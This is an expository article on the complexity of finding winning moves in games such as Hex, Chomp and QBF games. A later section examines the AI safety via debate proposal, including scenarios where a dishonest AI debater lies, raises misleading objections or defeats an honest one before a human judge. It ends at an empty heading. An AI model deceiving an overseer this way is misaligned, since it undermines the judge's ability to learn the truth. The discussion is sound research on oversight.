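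Rabin's three-move game has a finite counterpart. Player I writes down a quickly computable rule g that turns every n-bit number into a number of n + 1 bits. Player II names a number t of n + 1 bits. Player I then names an n-bit number k and wins if g(k) = t. There are twice as many possible values of t as of k, so Player II always has a winning t, and she wins at least half the time if she picks t at random. To be certain of winning, she can compute g(k) for every k and choose a number that never comes up, but this means applying the rule 2ⁿ times. No known polynomial-time algorithm is certain to find a winning t for every rule.

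## How hard it is to find the winning move, 1976 to 2020

In a finite game, the side that is right can always find its winning moves by exhaustive search, given enough time. In the 1970s complexity theorists began to ask how much time a faster method could save. They showed that for many board games, including Hex, a method that is fast on every position would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and hardly anyone expects such a method to exist. These results concern positions in the middle of a game. In 2019 Bodwin and Grossman proved a similar result about opening moves, for games whose winner we know in advance.

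### Deciding who wins a position

A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE. Deciding whether a QBF is true is PSPACE-complete, so to prove that a board game is PSPACE-hard, it is enough to find a fast way to turn any QBF into a position where a particular player can force a win exactly when the formula is true. A fast method for deciding who wins each position would then decide every QBF quickly too.

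Even and Tarjan (1976), in *A Combinatorial Problem Which Is Complete in Polynomial Space*, proved that deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete for a version of Hex on arbitrary networks. One player owns two points from the start and wins if she joins them with a path of her colour. The players take turns colouring the other points, and her opponent tries to block her. Demaine and Hearn add that the problem is still PSPACE-complete if no point has more than five links. It becomes easy if the players claim links instead of points, as in Bridg-It, and hard again if the links have directions.

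Reisch (1981), in *Hex ist PSPACE-vollständig*, proved that ordinary Hex positions are as hard as those on arbitrary networks, even though a Hex board is flat and its links can't cross. The main step was to translate QBFs into networks that we can draw without crossings. We can then imitate such networks by placing stones of both colours on a large Hex board, so that its empty cells behave like the points of a network. For a player who wants to join the top to the bottom, an opposing stone removes a cell, and a stone of her own links all the empty cells around it. A game of Hex can't last more moves than there are empty cells, so a computer can search it with polynomial memory. Together with the hardness proof, this makes the problem PSPACE-complete.

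As with QBFs, nobody has proved that Hex positions take a long time to decide. For chess and checkers on growing boards, where a game may last exponentially many moves, Demaine and Hearn report a proof that every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

Reisch's theorem is about the winner "in a given situation", on a board where the players may already have placed stones. For an empty board the answer is known, because Nash proved that the first player wins. A game that starts from an empty board may never reach a hard position, since the stones have to lie in particular places and one of the players may have no reason to put them there. Bodwin and Grossman point out that a talented player might be able to win from the start while avoiding the hard positions.

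### From truth to moves

A player with a device that decides whether any QBF is true could play the QBF game perfectly from any position she can win. On her turn, she sets her next bit to 0 and checks whether the remaining formula is true. If it is, she plays 0. If it isn't, she plays 1 without checking again, because the formula was true before her move and one of the two values must keep it true. Her opponent can't make the formula false on his turn, whichever value he picks. She needs only one query for each of her moves, or 100 queries in a 200-bit game where she sets half the bits.

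In the formula from the first section, ∃x ∀y ∃z : (x = 1 or y = 0) and z ≠ y, she first tries x = 0. This leaves ∀y ∃z : y = 0 and z ≠ y, which is false because he can choose y = 1. So she plays x = 1. If he replies y = 0, she tries z = 0, sees that the condition fails, and plays z = 1.

*Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* (Harsha, Mitropolsky and Rosen, 2022) studies downward self-reducible problems, which an algorithm can solve quickly if it has the answers to strictly smaller cases. QBFs have this property because fixing the first bit leaves a smaller formula. All such problems lie in PSPACE for the same reason that QBFs do.

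In a board game she has more moves to test. An empty 11 by 11 Hex board has 121 openings, and she tests at most 120 of them, because if those all lose, the last one wins. On her next turn 119 cells are empty, so she tests at most 118. Even if the players fill the whole board, she needs at most 3,660 queries.

A device for finding moves can also determine which side can win. Suppose it gives a winning move in every position that has one, and any legal move in the others. We let it play both sides from a given position until the game ends. The side that could win at the start stays in winning positions throughout, so it wins this game. Determining who can win from every position is therefore about as hard as playing every position perfectly.

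The query method needs an answer for each later position as well as for the opening. If she knows only that the opening formula is true, she can be sure that 0 or 1 is a winning first bit, but to find out which, she has to decide a formula just one bit shorter. Often this is no harder, because if she used a general method to learn that the opening formula is true, she can run it again on the later, smaller formulas. The difficulty arises when she learned the opening answer some other way. Nash's proof, for example, relies on the symmetry of the empty board, so it doesn't give her the answer for any later position.

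### Choosing a side

Bodwin and Grossman wanted to know how large this gap can be. In their simplest example, described earlier, the first player begins by choosing which side of another game to play. We can write the same idea as a formula. Take any QBF, call it F, and put a new bit s in front:

∃s : (s = 1 and F) or (s = 0 and not F)

This formula is true for every F, so we can tell that it's true without examining F. Her only winning first move is to set s to the truth value of F (1 if true, 0 if false), so finding it is exactly as hard as deciding F. Since F can be any QBF, knowing that she can win doesn't make that move any easier to find in the worst case.

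The proof for Chomp has a similar form. Bodwin and Grossman observe that the argument comes down to the logical truth "X or not X", where X is the claim that the smallest bite wins. They ask whether any natural game has a strategy-stealing proof based on a different logical truth.

A game with a built-in choice of sides is artificial, and its difficulty might not carry over to games in which the first player's advantage comes from symmetry or from a harmless first move. So Bodwin and Grossman turned to two simple classes of games, one that includes Hex and one that includes Chomp.

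### Two copies of a Hex position

In a Maker-Maker game, two players take turns claiming items from a finite collection. Each has a list of winning sets, and the first to own a whole set from her list wins. The game is symmetric if relabelling the items turns one player's list into the other's. Hex is a symmetric Maker-Maker game, with cells as items, and so is tic-tac-toe, where both players have the same eight lines. In another, players claim whole numbers from 1 to n and try to collect k evenly spaced ones. If n is large enough for a given k, that game can't end in a draw. Nash's argument shows that the second player can't have a winning strategy in any symmetric Maker-Maker game, so the first player has one when draws are impossible.

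Bodwin and Grossman proved that finding a winning first move in these games is PSPACE-hard, even when draws are impossible and both players have the same winning sets. A full list of winning sets could be exponentially long, so the algorithm instead receives small circuits that recognise them.

The proof starts from a Hex position Q in which Red is to move, of the kind that Reisch showed to be hard. From Q we build a new game that the first player is certain to win, in which her winning opening shows who wins Q. A first attempt uses the empty cells of Q and two extra items, r and b. Taking r is meant to be a choice to play Red in Q, and taking b a choice to play Blue. Both players have the same winning sets:

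- r and any cells that complete a red chain in Q
- b and any cells that complete a blue chain in Q
- r and b together

If she takes r, he has to take b at once, or she completes the pair. She then moves first in Q as Red, so if r is a winning opening, Red wins Q. If she takes b, he has to take r, and she then moves first in Q as Blue, although it was Red's turn in Q. In many Hex positions, whoever moves next wins. If Q is one of these, r and b are both winning openings, so if the algorithm returns b, we can't tell whether Red wins Q.

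This already happens when Q is an empty board with a single cell, q, on which any stone wins. The winning sets are then {r, q}, {b, q} and {r, b}, so any two of the three win. The first player gets two of them whichever she takes first.

Bodwin and Grossman solve the problem by using two copies of Q. They keep the pair r and b, and change the other winning sets:

- r and any cells that complete a red chain on at least one copy
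- b and any cells that complete a blue chain on both copies

When the board has a single cell, whose two copies we call p and q, the winning sets are now {r, p}, {r, q}, {r, b} and {b, p, q}.

| Her opening | With one copy | With two copies |
|---|---|---|
| r | Wins | Wins |
| b | Wins | Loses |
| a cell | Wins | Loses |

If she takes r, any of the other three items completes a pair for her, and he can't take them all. If she takes b, he takes r and can then win with p or q, and she can take only one of them. If she takes a cell, he takes r and again has two ways to win. So r is her only winning opening, and this correctly shows that Red, who is to move, wins Q.

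The new game never ends in a draw, whatever Q is. If one player owns both r and b when everything has been claimed, that player has a winning set. Otherwise one player owns r and the other owns b. Since a full Hex board always has a winner, each copy contains either a red chain for the owner of r or a blue chain for the owner of b. If at least one copy has a red chain, the owner of r has a winning set. If neither does, the owner of b has a blue chain in both copies, and so has a winning set.

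Now suppose that Blue wins Q even though Red moves first. She opens with b, he has to take r, and she puts a stone anywhere. Whenever he then plays on one copy, she replies on the same copy with Blue's winning strategy. An extra stone never hurts, so she gets a blue chain on both copies and wins. If she opens with anything else, he takes b and can use the same replies against her. If she opened with a cell, she first has to take r to stop his pair, and he then answers her opening stone on the same copy. So b is her only winning opening.

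Suppose instead that Red wins Q. If she opens with b, he takes r, and she has to place the first stone on one of the copies. He ignores that copy and moves first as Red on the other, where he can force a red chain. He needs only one, so b is a losing opening.

The algorithm therefore returns b exactly when Blue wins Q, and a fast algorithm for finding opening moves would quickly determine who wins any Hex position. The construction needs two copies of Q because she can't move first in both, whereas with only one she could take b and still move first in Q.

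Nash's argument immediately implies that the first player wins the new game. Bodwin and Grossman contrast their theorem with one by Jesper Byskov, who proved in 2004 that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a symmetric Maker-Maker game is a first-player win or a draw. When draws are impossible, the first player always wins, but finding a winning move is still PSPACE-hard.

### One item below all the others

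The proof for games like Chomp is much shorter. Chomp is a poset game, in which players take turns removing an item from a partially ordered collection along with everything below it, and whoever has nothing left to remove loses. In Chomp, the items are all the squares except the poisoned one. Daniel Grier proved in 2013 that deciding who wins an arbitrary poset game is PSPACE-complete. But if one item lies below all the others, the first player wins, by the same argument as in Chomp.

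If we add a new item, m, below everything in any poset game P, the first player can remove m and force her opponent to move first in P.

- If whoever moves first in P loses, removing m wins. Nothing else does, because any other opening removes m as well and leaves a position that she could have reached by a first move in P. All first moves in P lose.
- If whoever moves first in P wins, removing m hands that advantage to her opponent, so she has to open with something else.

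For example, let P consist of two items with neither above the other. The first player loses in P, because each player takes one item and she then has nothing left to take. With m added, the first player should remove m. If P is instead a single item, the first player wins by taking it. With m added, she should still take the original item, which removes m too.

So m is a winning opening exactly when the first player loses P. An algorithm that quickly finds a winning opening in every poset game with a lowest item could therefore be used to quickly determine who wins any poset game. The algorithm receives a complete list of the items and their order, so the difficulty doesn't come from a compressed description of the game.

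### The empty board

Neither theorem applies to Hex from an empty board or Chomp from a full bar. The theorems are about the hardest games in a class, and other games in that class may be easy. Hex also has only one opening position for each board size, so the input to an algorithm would be the size n. Complexity theorists would write n in unary, as a row of n strokes, so that a polynomial-time algorithm has enough time to look at all n² cells. In decimal notation, the input for a 1,000 by 1,000 board would be only four digits long.

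Bodwin and Grossman explain why the usual kind of hardness proof is out of reach for such a problem. No problem with unary inputs can be NP-complete unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. Proving the Hex problem PSPACE-complete would therefore show either that every NP problem has such an algorithm or that NP and PSPACE differ. Nobody has proved either, and each would be a breakthrough.

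Fixing one bit at a time leads to an even stronger conclusion. Suppose we could quickly translate every QBF into a question of the form "does opening at cell c win on an empty n by n board?" Formulas up to a given length would translate to boards whose size is at most polynomial in that length. These boards have polynomially many cells in total, so there would be only polynomially many different questions.

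We can fix the bits of a QBF one at a time, which splits every formula into two at each step. If two formulas translate into the same question, they have the same truth value, so we need to keep only one. We therefore never keep more formulas than there are questions. When every bit has a value, we evaluate the remaining formulas and work back to the original QBF. This would decide every QBF in polynomial time without finding any winning moves in Hex. So unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time, no such translation exists. The Hex problem could still be hard, but a proof would have to use another notion of hardness, and Bodwin and Grossman say it is unclear which.

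The question about small circuits is open for a similar reason. Polynomial-size circuits that decide arbitrary Hex positions would give polynomial-size circuits for every problem in PSPACE, which few complexity theorists expect. A small circuit that only has to win from the empty board might still exist, because its moves could avoid the hard positions.

Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026) write in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* that explicit winning strategies are still known only for relatively small boards. They ask how short a winning chain the first player can guarantee. The answer was already known to be three stones on a 3 by 3 board and five on a 4 by 4 board. For the 5 by 5 board, they prove by hand that she can guarantee a chain of seven stones but not six, as Campbell conjectured in 2004. On a strip five cells wide and infinitely long, five stones are enough.

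A computer can sometimes play Chomp perfectly even where nobody has found a rule for winning. A bar with four rows and n columns has roughly n⁴/24 positions, so a computer can work through them in polynomial time. Garg (2026) did this for bars with up to 3,000 columns in *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp*. The computation took about 70 minutes on a laptop and found 961,619,972 positions in which the player to move loses. For any given lengths of the top three rows, at most one length of the bottom row produces such a position. If two lengths did, a player could shorten the bottom row from the longer to the shorter, but no move leads from one losing position to another.

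The list hasn't led to a simple description of the lost positions. Garg had conjectured from bars with up to 500 columns that the bottom row in these positions tends to be about 2/9 as long as the top row. With up to 3,000 columns, the data split into two groups with ratios near 1/4 and 0.18, and the 2/9 figure turned out to come from mixing them. Working through all positions also becomes impractical as the number of rows grows. A bar with 40 rows and 41 columns has about 2 × 10²³ positions.

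### Other solutions that must exist

A large branch of complexity theory studies search problems that have a solution for every input. Such a problem belongs to TFNP if a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time. Bodwin and Grossman compare their games with a TFNP problem based on the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons share a hole. A circuit that turns every n-bit string into a string of n − 1 bits has twice as many inputs as possible outputs, so at least two inputs have the same output.

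To check such a pair, we run the circuit twice. Finding one can take much longer. If the outputs are evenly spread and we try inputs at random, we need about 2^(n/2) attempts before an output repeats, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 200. Finding a prime factor of a number is also in TFNP. *Total Search Problems in ZPP* (2025) explains that TFNP probably has no single hardest problem, so researchers mostly study subclasses that do have one. The pigeonhole problem defines the subclass PWPP. Some problems have not been placed in any of the subclasses, and *Hierarchies within TFNP* (2025) gives the example of producing a large prime without random choices. A theorem guarantees that there is always a prime between a number and its double, but it doesn't identify that prime.

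In TFNP, the guarantee that a solution exists seems to limit how hard a problem can be. Harsha and colleagues cite a result by Megiddo and Papadimitriou that if a TFNP problem were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP. To see why, suppose we could translate every logical formula into a circuit like the one above, so that any pair of inputs with the same output told us whether some choice of values makes the formula true. For a formula that no choice makes true, such a pair would be a short proof of this. If NP equals coNP, every such formula has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, which most complexity theorists doubt.

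No such limit applies to finding winning moves, because a winning move is much harder to check than a pair of inputs. Bodwin and Grossman note that there is generally no short certificate showing that a move wins. To check a move, we have to decide who wins from the position it leads to, which may itself be PSPACE-hard. The argument about NP and coNP doesn't set a limit here either. Its counterpart would only show that PSPACE contains the opposite of each of its problems, which we already know because an algorithm that decides who wins can just as easily report who loses.

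Some winning strategies are easy to check. In a parity game, two players push a token along the arrows of a network forever, and the numbers it passes infinitely often determine the winner. The player who can win needs only a table with one move for each point in the network, and a computer can check in polynomial time that the table works. *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy* (Gajulapalli, Ghentiyala and colleagues, 2025) treats finding a winning strategy in a parity game as a TFNP problem. For a general game, such a table would be exponentially long.

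The way inputs are chosen can also guarantee that a solution exists. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) shows that if some problems in NP are hard on average in a suitably strong sense, then some search problems are hard on average even though every input drawn has a solution. Whether average-case hardness in NP also implies average-case hardness in TFNP, where every possible input must have a solution, is a central open question.

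Bodwin and Grossman asked for a theory of PSPACE search problems that are guaranteed to have solutions, a class they called TFPSPACE. Later, in 2021, Kleinberg, Korten, Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou introduced a hierarchy of such problems that covers part of the range between TFNP and PSPACE. TFNP is its lowest level. At the second level, checking a solution may require checking a "for all" statement, at the third a "for all" followed by a "there is", and so on.

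In Range Avoidance, one of the problems on the second level, we are given a circuit with one more output bit than input bits and have to find an output it never produces. This is player II's task in the finite counterpart of Rabin's game. A proposed solution is hard to check because we have to rule out every input.

Gajulapalli and colleagues studied problems in this hierarchy that an algorithm can solve quickly from the answers to smaller cases. They proved that such a problem reduces to a local search, which moves from one candidate to a better one nearby until there is none. The search may use a device that solves problems from the level below, and it may still take exponentially many steps. The result holds on every level of the hierarchy, but each level allows only a fixed number of alternations between "for all" and "there is", while in Hex that number grows with the board.

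## The debate proposal of 2018 and its assumption of optimal play

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debates with each other, to answer questions that are too hard for the human judge. Complexity theorists had already studied such contests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the idea to work from 1981 on arguments between two provers with unlimited computing power, and to stronger results by Feige and Kilian in 1997.

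### The debate game

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner, for example the debater who said the most useful true thing.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, so it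 can be short. That line is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if both debaters choose their statements well.

The debates are used for training. Afterwards the system can state its answer without a debate, in the hope that it has learned to give answers it could defend. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

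"AI safety via debate" tested the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, three revealed by each debater. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and both chose their pixels by simulating 10,000 continuations per move. The judge recognised 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels, and 88.9 percent when the pixels came from debaters who had to commit to a digit at the start.

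The honest debater won 87.4 percent of the time when moving first and 90.4 percent when moving second. Irving and colleagues explain the second mover's advantage by strategy stealing. A debater who has a winning strategy for moving first can also use it when she moves second. She ignores the pixel her opponent has just revealed, makes the move her strategy calls for, and then counts the ignored pixel as his reply. If the strategy calls for the ignored pixel, she reveals any other, much as in Nash's proof. The judge sees the same six pixels regardless of their order, so the debater still wins. Nash's proof shows that the stolen strategy does not exist, but here the debater may have one.

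### Why the honest debater has a winning strategy

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and put no limit on the debaters' computing power. They showed that for every problem in PSPACE we can choose such a judge so that a debate with polynomially many statements, played optimally, gives the right answer.

The proof translates the question into a QBF that is true exactly when the answer is yes. Alice argues for yes and sets the "there is" bits, Bob argues for no and sets the "for all" bits, and the judge checks the condition at the end. As in any QBF game, the side that is right, here the honest debater, has a winning strategy.

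Without any statements, the judge can only answer questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. With one statement from Alice, the judge can settle any problem in NP, because Alice can state a solution for the judge to check. Each extra statement adds another "for all" or "there is", but debates can settle every problem in PSPACE only if the number of statements may grow with the size of the question.

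*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any question a debate can decide, the judge needs only about log n queries to the transcript, where n is the size of the question.

The debaters in the theorem do the hard computation. If a polynomial-time program could play the winning side of every debate, we could decide every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time by letting it play both sides. So the theorem can cover problems that can't be solved in polynomial time only because it allows the debaters unlimited computation, an assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call "too-strong". Debaters who run in polynomial time could still help a judge who has much less time, but the theorem doesn't establish when they would.

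### Counting primes by halves

One example in the 2018 paper is a debate about the number of primes up to 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and says how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob chooses a half to challenge. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge then tests whether it is prime.

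There are 31 primes up to 128. Suppose Alice says 32. These are the ranges that Bob challenges, starting with the whole:

| Range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–128 | 32 | 31 |
| 65–128 | 14 | 13 |
| 65–96 | 7 | 6 |
| 81–96 | 3 | 2 |
| 81–88 | 2 | 1 |
| 85–88 | 1 | 0 |
| 87–88 | 1 | 0 |
| 87 | 1 | 0 |

Alice ends up claiming that 87 is prime, but it is 3 × 29, so Bob wins. At each split, she told the truth about the half that isn't in the table. If Bob had challenged one of those halves, she could have given true counts from then on and won.

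To avoid this, Bob has to count primes. Once he knows that Alice's count for a range is wrong, he needs the true count for only one of its halves. If she got that half wrong, he challenges it. Otherwise, he challenges the other half. When Alice is honest, she needs the same counts to split her total correctly.

For large n this is far too much work. Irving and colleagues cite a method by Lagarias and Odlyzko that takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which the University of Bonn's *Analytic Computation of the prime-counting Function* describes as the fastest known for very large numbers. Its inventors never implemented it, because they expected a very large constant factor in the running time. For n = 200, even without that factor, a single count takes about 10³⁰ steps, or 40 billion years at a trillion steps a second. The record list of primecount, a program for counting primes, goes up to 10²⁹,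 a number with only 97 bits, and such computations often take weeks or months. Later challenges take less work, because Bob can test every number once the range is short enough, but he has to get through about a hundred harder ones first. The judge checks 200 additions and tests one 61-digit number, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

Now suppose that neither debater can count the primes in a range of more than about a billion numbers, and that somebody has told Alice the correct total for n = 200. She must still say how many of the primes lie in the lower half, which she can estimate closely but will almost certainly not get exactly right. Because her total is correct, an error in one half means an opposite error in the other, so Bob can challenge either half without counting. After 170 challenges, about a billion numbers are left. Her count for them is almost certainly wrong,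 and Bob can now find the wrong half every time. Alice loses with a true claim, although she has a winning strategy. She would almost certainly have lost with a false total as well, so the judge learns nothing about the total from Bob's win.

### What the proposal left open

Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They acknowledged that "optimal play is unachievable for any practical system", so what matters is how nearly optimal debaters behave. Such debaters might still try to be honest and only occasionally miss an argument, but Irving and colleagues called this hope "far from a solid argument".

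Irving, Christiano and Amodei did not know whether training would lead to good play. In one scenario they described, both debaters learn to be honest and to point out lies. Once neither lies, they forget how to point out lies, and one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. The researchers also worried that a system might need more capacity to win a debate about a question than to know the answer.

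Alice might also be so much stronger than Bob that he can't refute her lies. Using the same network for both debaters makes them equally strong. Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute. Seeing Alice's activations doesn't help Bob if she doesn't know where her error is either, as happens in what researchers later called obfuscated arguments.

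In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) focus their criticism on training. A winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it, and they doubt that any AI will solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE problems. They think an AI's advantage over humans is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world. In their model, the debaters have to learn the judge's rule from one verdict per debate. In some cases, two opposing debaters can't learn to give correct answers, while two cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. So even when the honest side has a winning strategy, training the debaters against each other may not be the best way to find the truth.

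Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be able to say that they don't know. Debate would be useless if a debater could say this about every question, so she also has to convince the judge that her ignorance is justified. Their example is a debate of 100 statements about who wins a long game. Alice says that 100 moves aren't enough to settle it. She and Bob then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise she has shown that the outcome depends on longer lines of play. This test also assumes good players, since a weak Bob may fail to win within 100 moves even when a better player would win in 50.

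### When perfect debaters tell the truth

In the theorem, the judge's rule is chosen so that the honest debater can always win, but this is not guaranteed with a human judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to the correct answer, and they study when this happens in a simple model.

In the model, the world is a list of features, and the question depends on some of them. Both debaters know all the features. They take turns revealing one feature each and can't lie about it. The judge starts with correct probabilities for the features and updates them properly, but doesn't consider that the debaters chose what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

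If each debater can reveal N features and the question depends on at most N, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal everything that matters. With one more relevant feature, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. For example, suppose the question is whether ten conditions all hold, and they do. The judge initially gives each a probability of 1/2, and each debater can make six statements. The honest debater reveals six of the conditions, and the opponent talks about something irrelevant. Four conditions are still unknown, so the judge puts the probability at 1/16. Two perfect debaters would foresee this and both answer 1/16, although the correct answer is 1. More computing power wouldn't help the honest debater, because there is no winning strategy to find.

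Kovařík and Carey describe two other kinds of difficult question. In one, every new feature may reverse the answer, as when the question is whether an odd number of features are present. The judge may keep changing their answer until the last relevant feature is known. In the other, a dishonest debater can raise a problem that looks serious and takes the honest debater several statements to rebut. The dishonest debater can keep raising such problems until the debate ends.

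Debate works much better when the features are independent pieces of evidence. Their effects on the judge add up if we measure them on a suitable scale, so a debater's best strategy is to reveal the strongest evidence for her side. She can easily do this if she knows how strong each piece is.

All these results assume optimal debaters. Kovařík and Carey left weaker debaters to future work and suggested studying them by giving two copies of the same debating program different amounts of computing time. They expected the stronger debater to win some debates even when it had the worse side.

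### Two ways to debate 19 by 19 Hex

Some people play Hex on boards as large as 19 by 19, according to *Hex Information*, a guide from the International Computer Games Association. Suppose Alice claims that the first player has a winning strategy on a 19 by 19 board, and Bob claims that the second player has one. We know Alice is right, but whether she can win the debate depends on how she has to defend her claim.

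If the honest debater is allowed to give a proof, she presents Nash's half-page argument, and Bob has to say which step is wrong. If he denies that a full board always has a winner, she asks him for a counterexample and uses Gale's walk to find a winning chain on it. The walk follows at most 1,158 edges.

Bob may instead insist that the second player has a winning strategy and hand over a program that plays it. Alice can refute him with one game of at most 361 moves, even if she is bad at Hex. She lets the program play second and steals its strategy for her own moves, as in Nash's proof, ignoring one of her own stones. If she wins, the program has lost. If she loses, taking the ignored stone off the board leaves a game in which her side moved second, followed the program's advice throughout, and still lost. Either way, the game produces a loss for Bob's program, however good it is.

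Alice does need to be good at Hex if the debate consists of playing the game. Irving and colleagues suggest this kind of debate for Go, where two debaters can argue about who wins by playing, and the judge only has to check the rules and the score. In Hex, Alice would move first and Bob second, and the debates in the PSPACE theorem have the same form. Alice therefore has to choose an opening, but Hayward's *hex etc* (2022) lists finding a winning first move as an open problem for every board of size 11 by 11 or larger. A stronger Bob can beat her even though she moves first, and the judge would then accept a false claim.

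To defend the same true claim, Alice therefore needs either a short proof that anyone can learn or a way of winning at Hex that nobody has found, depending on the form of the debate. The free-form debates that Irving and colleagues have in mind would let her choose the proof.

Now suppose she claims that opening in the centre wins. Hayward lists as an open question whether the most central opening always wins, though many players would guess that it does. Nash's argument doesn't show which opening wins, and nobody knows another short proof. Even on the 10 by 10 board, Hayward gives results for only four of the 50 openings that differ by more than a rotation of the board, of which two win and two lose. On the 19 by 19 board, the debaters can only play on from the centre, and whoever is right has a winning strategy that neither of them knows.

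The honest answer today is that nobody knows, but Alice can't defend that answer with the test for long games. At most 360 moves remain after the opening, so a debate of 360 statements is long enough to finish the game. She would instead have to convince the judge that neither she nor Bob plays well enough for the result to count.

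## When the side in the right loses between limited players, 2019 to 2020

If neither debater can follow the winning strategy, being right does not in general give the honest one an advantage over an equally limited opponent. Bodwin and Grossman describe a three-move game in which the side in the right probably loses almost every time if both players have limited computing time.

### A circuit with a secret

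1. Player 1 publishes a circuit C, which accepts or rejects each n-bit input.
2. Player 2 names an input. If C accepts it, she wins.
3. If C rejects it, player 1 names an input. If C accepts that one, he wins, and otherwise she does.

Player 2 has a winning strategy. If C accepts at least one input, she names such an input and wins immediately. If C accepts none, she can name anything, because he will fail too. Written like a QBF, the claim she defends is true:

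∀C ∃x ∀z : C(x) = 1 or C(z) = 0

To follow this strategy, she has to find an accepted input, and all known general methods for that take exponential time in the worst case. Player 1 can exploit this with a one-way function, a function f that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose we pick an n-bit x at random and give a feasible algorithm only f(x). Even if the algorithm uses randomness, its chance of finding any input with that output eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that some NP problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

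Player 1 picks x at random, computes y = f(x), and publishes a circuit that accepts only the inputs that f maps to y. Player 2 can read the whole circuit, but she has to invert f to name an input it accepts. When she fails, Player 1 names x and wins.

For n = 128, f could encrypt a fixed message with the AES cipher, using the input as the key. Player 1 encrypts the message once, which takes a circuit of only tens of thousands of logic gates. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years, and nobody knows a much faster method for ordinary computers. If player 2 tries 10¹⁸ keys, her chance of winning is below 1 in 10²⁰.

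Player 2 has neither a single-strategy guarantee nor an opponent-dependent one, because an opponent who picks x at random beats each of her feasible strategies almost every time. Player 1, who is in the wrong, has a single-strategy guarantee against all feasible opponents, which neither player had in Rabin's game.

Player 1 needs to toss coins for this and to remember x. Suppose he never tosses coins and she has a copy of his program. She picks any input w and runs the program to see what he would name after w. If the circuit accepts w or his predicted answer, she names the one it accepts. If it rejects both, she names w, he gives the answer she predicted, and she wins. She therefore has an opponent-dependent guarantee against players without coins, though she needs slightly more time than they do. She still has no single-strategy guarantee, because each of her feasible strategies fails for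 almost every x, and an opponent's program may have one of those values built in.

### Moving first in Hex and in Chomp

In Hex, limited computing time can't turn the game against the first player in this way, as long as she has enough time to simulate her opponent. The proof is a variant of Nash's. Suppose the second player has a feasible strategy T that beats every feasible first player. As in Nash's proof, the first player steals it by placing a stone, ignoring it, and answering each of his moves with her own copy of T. On an 11 by 11 board she runs T at most 60 times and needs only simple bookkeeping besides, so her strategy is feasible too. If he plays T, she wins, because without her ignored stone he is a feasible first player facing T. So T loses to a feasible first player, which contradicts the assumption.

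The proof also covers strategies that toss coins. If T won more than half the time against every feasible first player, then the first player in the proof and her opponent using T would each win more than half of their games against each other, which is impossible.

Bodwin and Grossman conclude that even players with limited computing power should prefer to move first in such games, because "playing an extra move is never disadvantageous". The condition about simulation matters because if both players have the same strict time limit per move and T uses all of it, the first player can't run T and do her bookkeeping in time. This problem doesn't arise if both players only have to run in polynomial time, because adding a little bookkeeping to T keeps the running time polynomial.

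The proof shows that the first player is at no disadvantage, but it doesn't give her a feasible way to win. It guarantees only that every feasible strategy for the second player loses to some feasible strategy for the first, which may depend on the opponent. The second player may have the same kind of guarantee. If a first player's program uses no randomness and doesn't play perfectly, some sequence of replies beats it. On an 11 by 11 board that sequence has at most 60 moves, so an opponent can easily store it.

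Moving first offers less protection in Chomp, where an extra move can do harm. Suppose neither player knows how to win on a bar with 40 rows. If the first player opens by eating everything below the top two rows, the second player can win easily with the strategy for two-row bars, even though he might never have found a winning opening on the full bar.

For this reason, Bodwin and Grossman say that limited players don't clearly benefit from moving first in such games. A weaker version of the argument still works. If the first player has a copy of the second player's program, she can run it to see how he would reply to the smallest bite, open with that reply herself, and let the program choose her later moves. So in Chomp, too, no feasible strategy for the second player beats every feasible first player. But she has to take her opening from a strategy that already works well for the second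 player, whereas in Hex she can open anywhere.

### Debates between people

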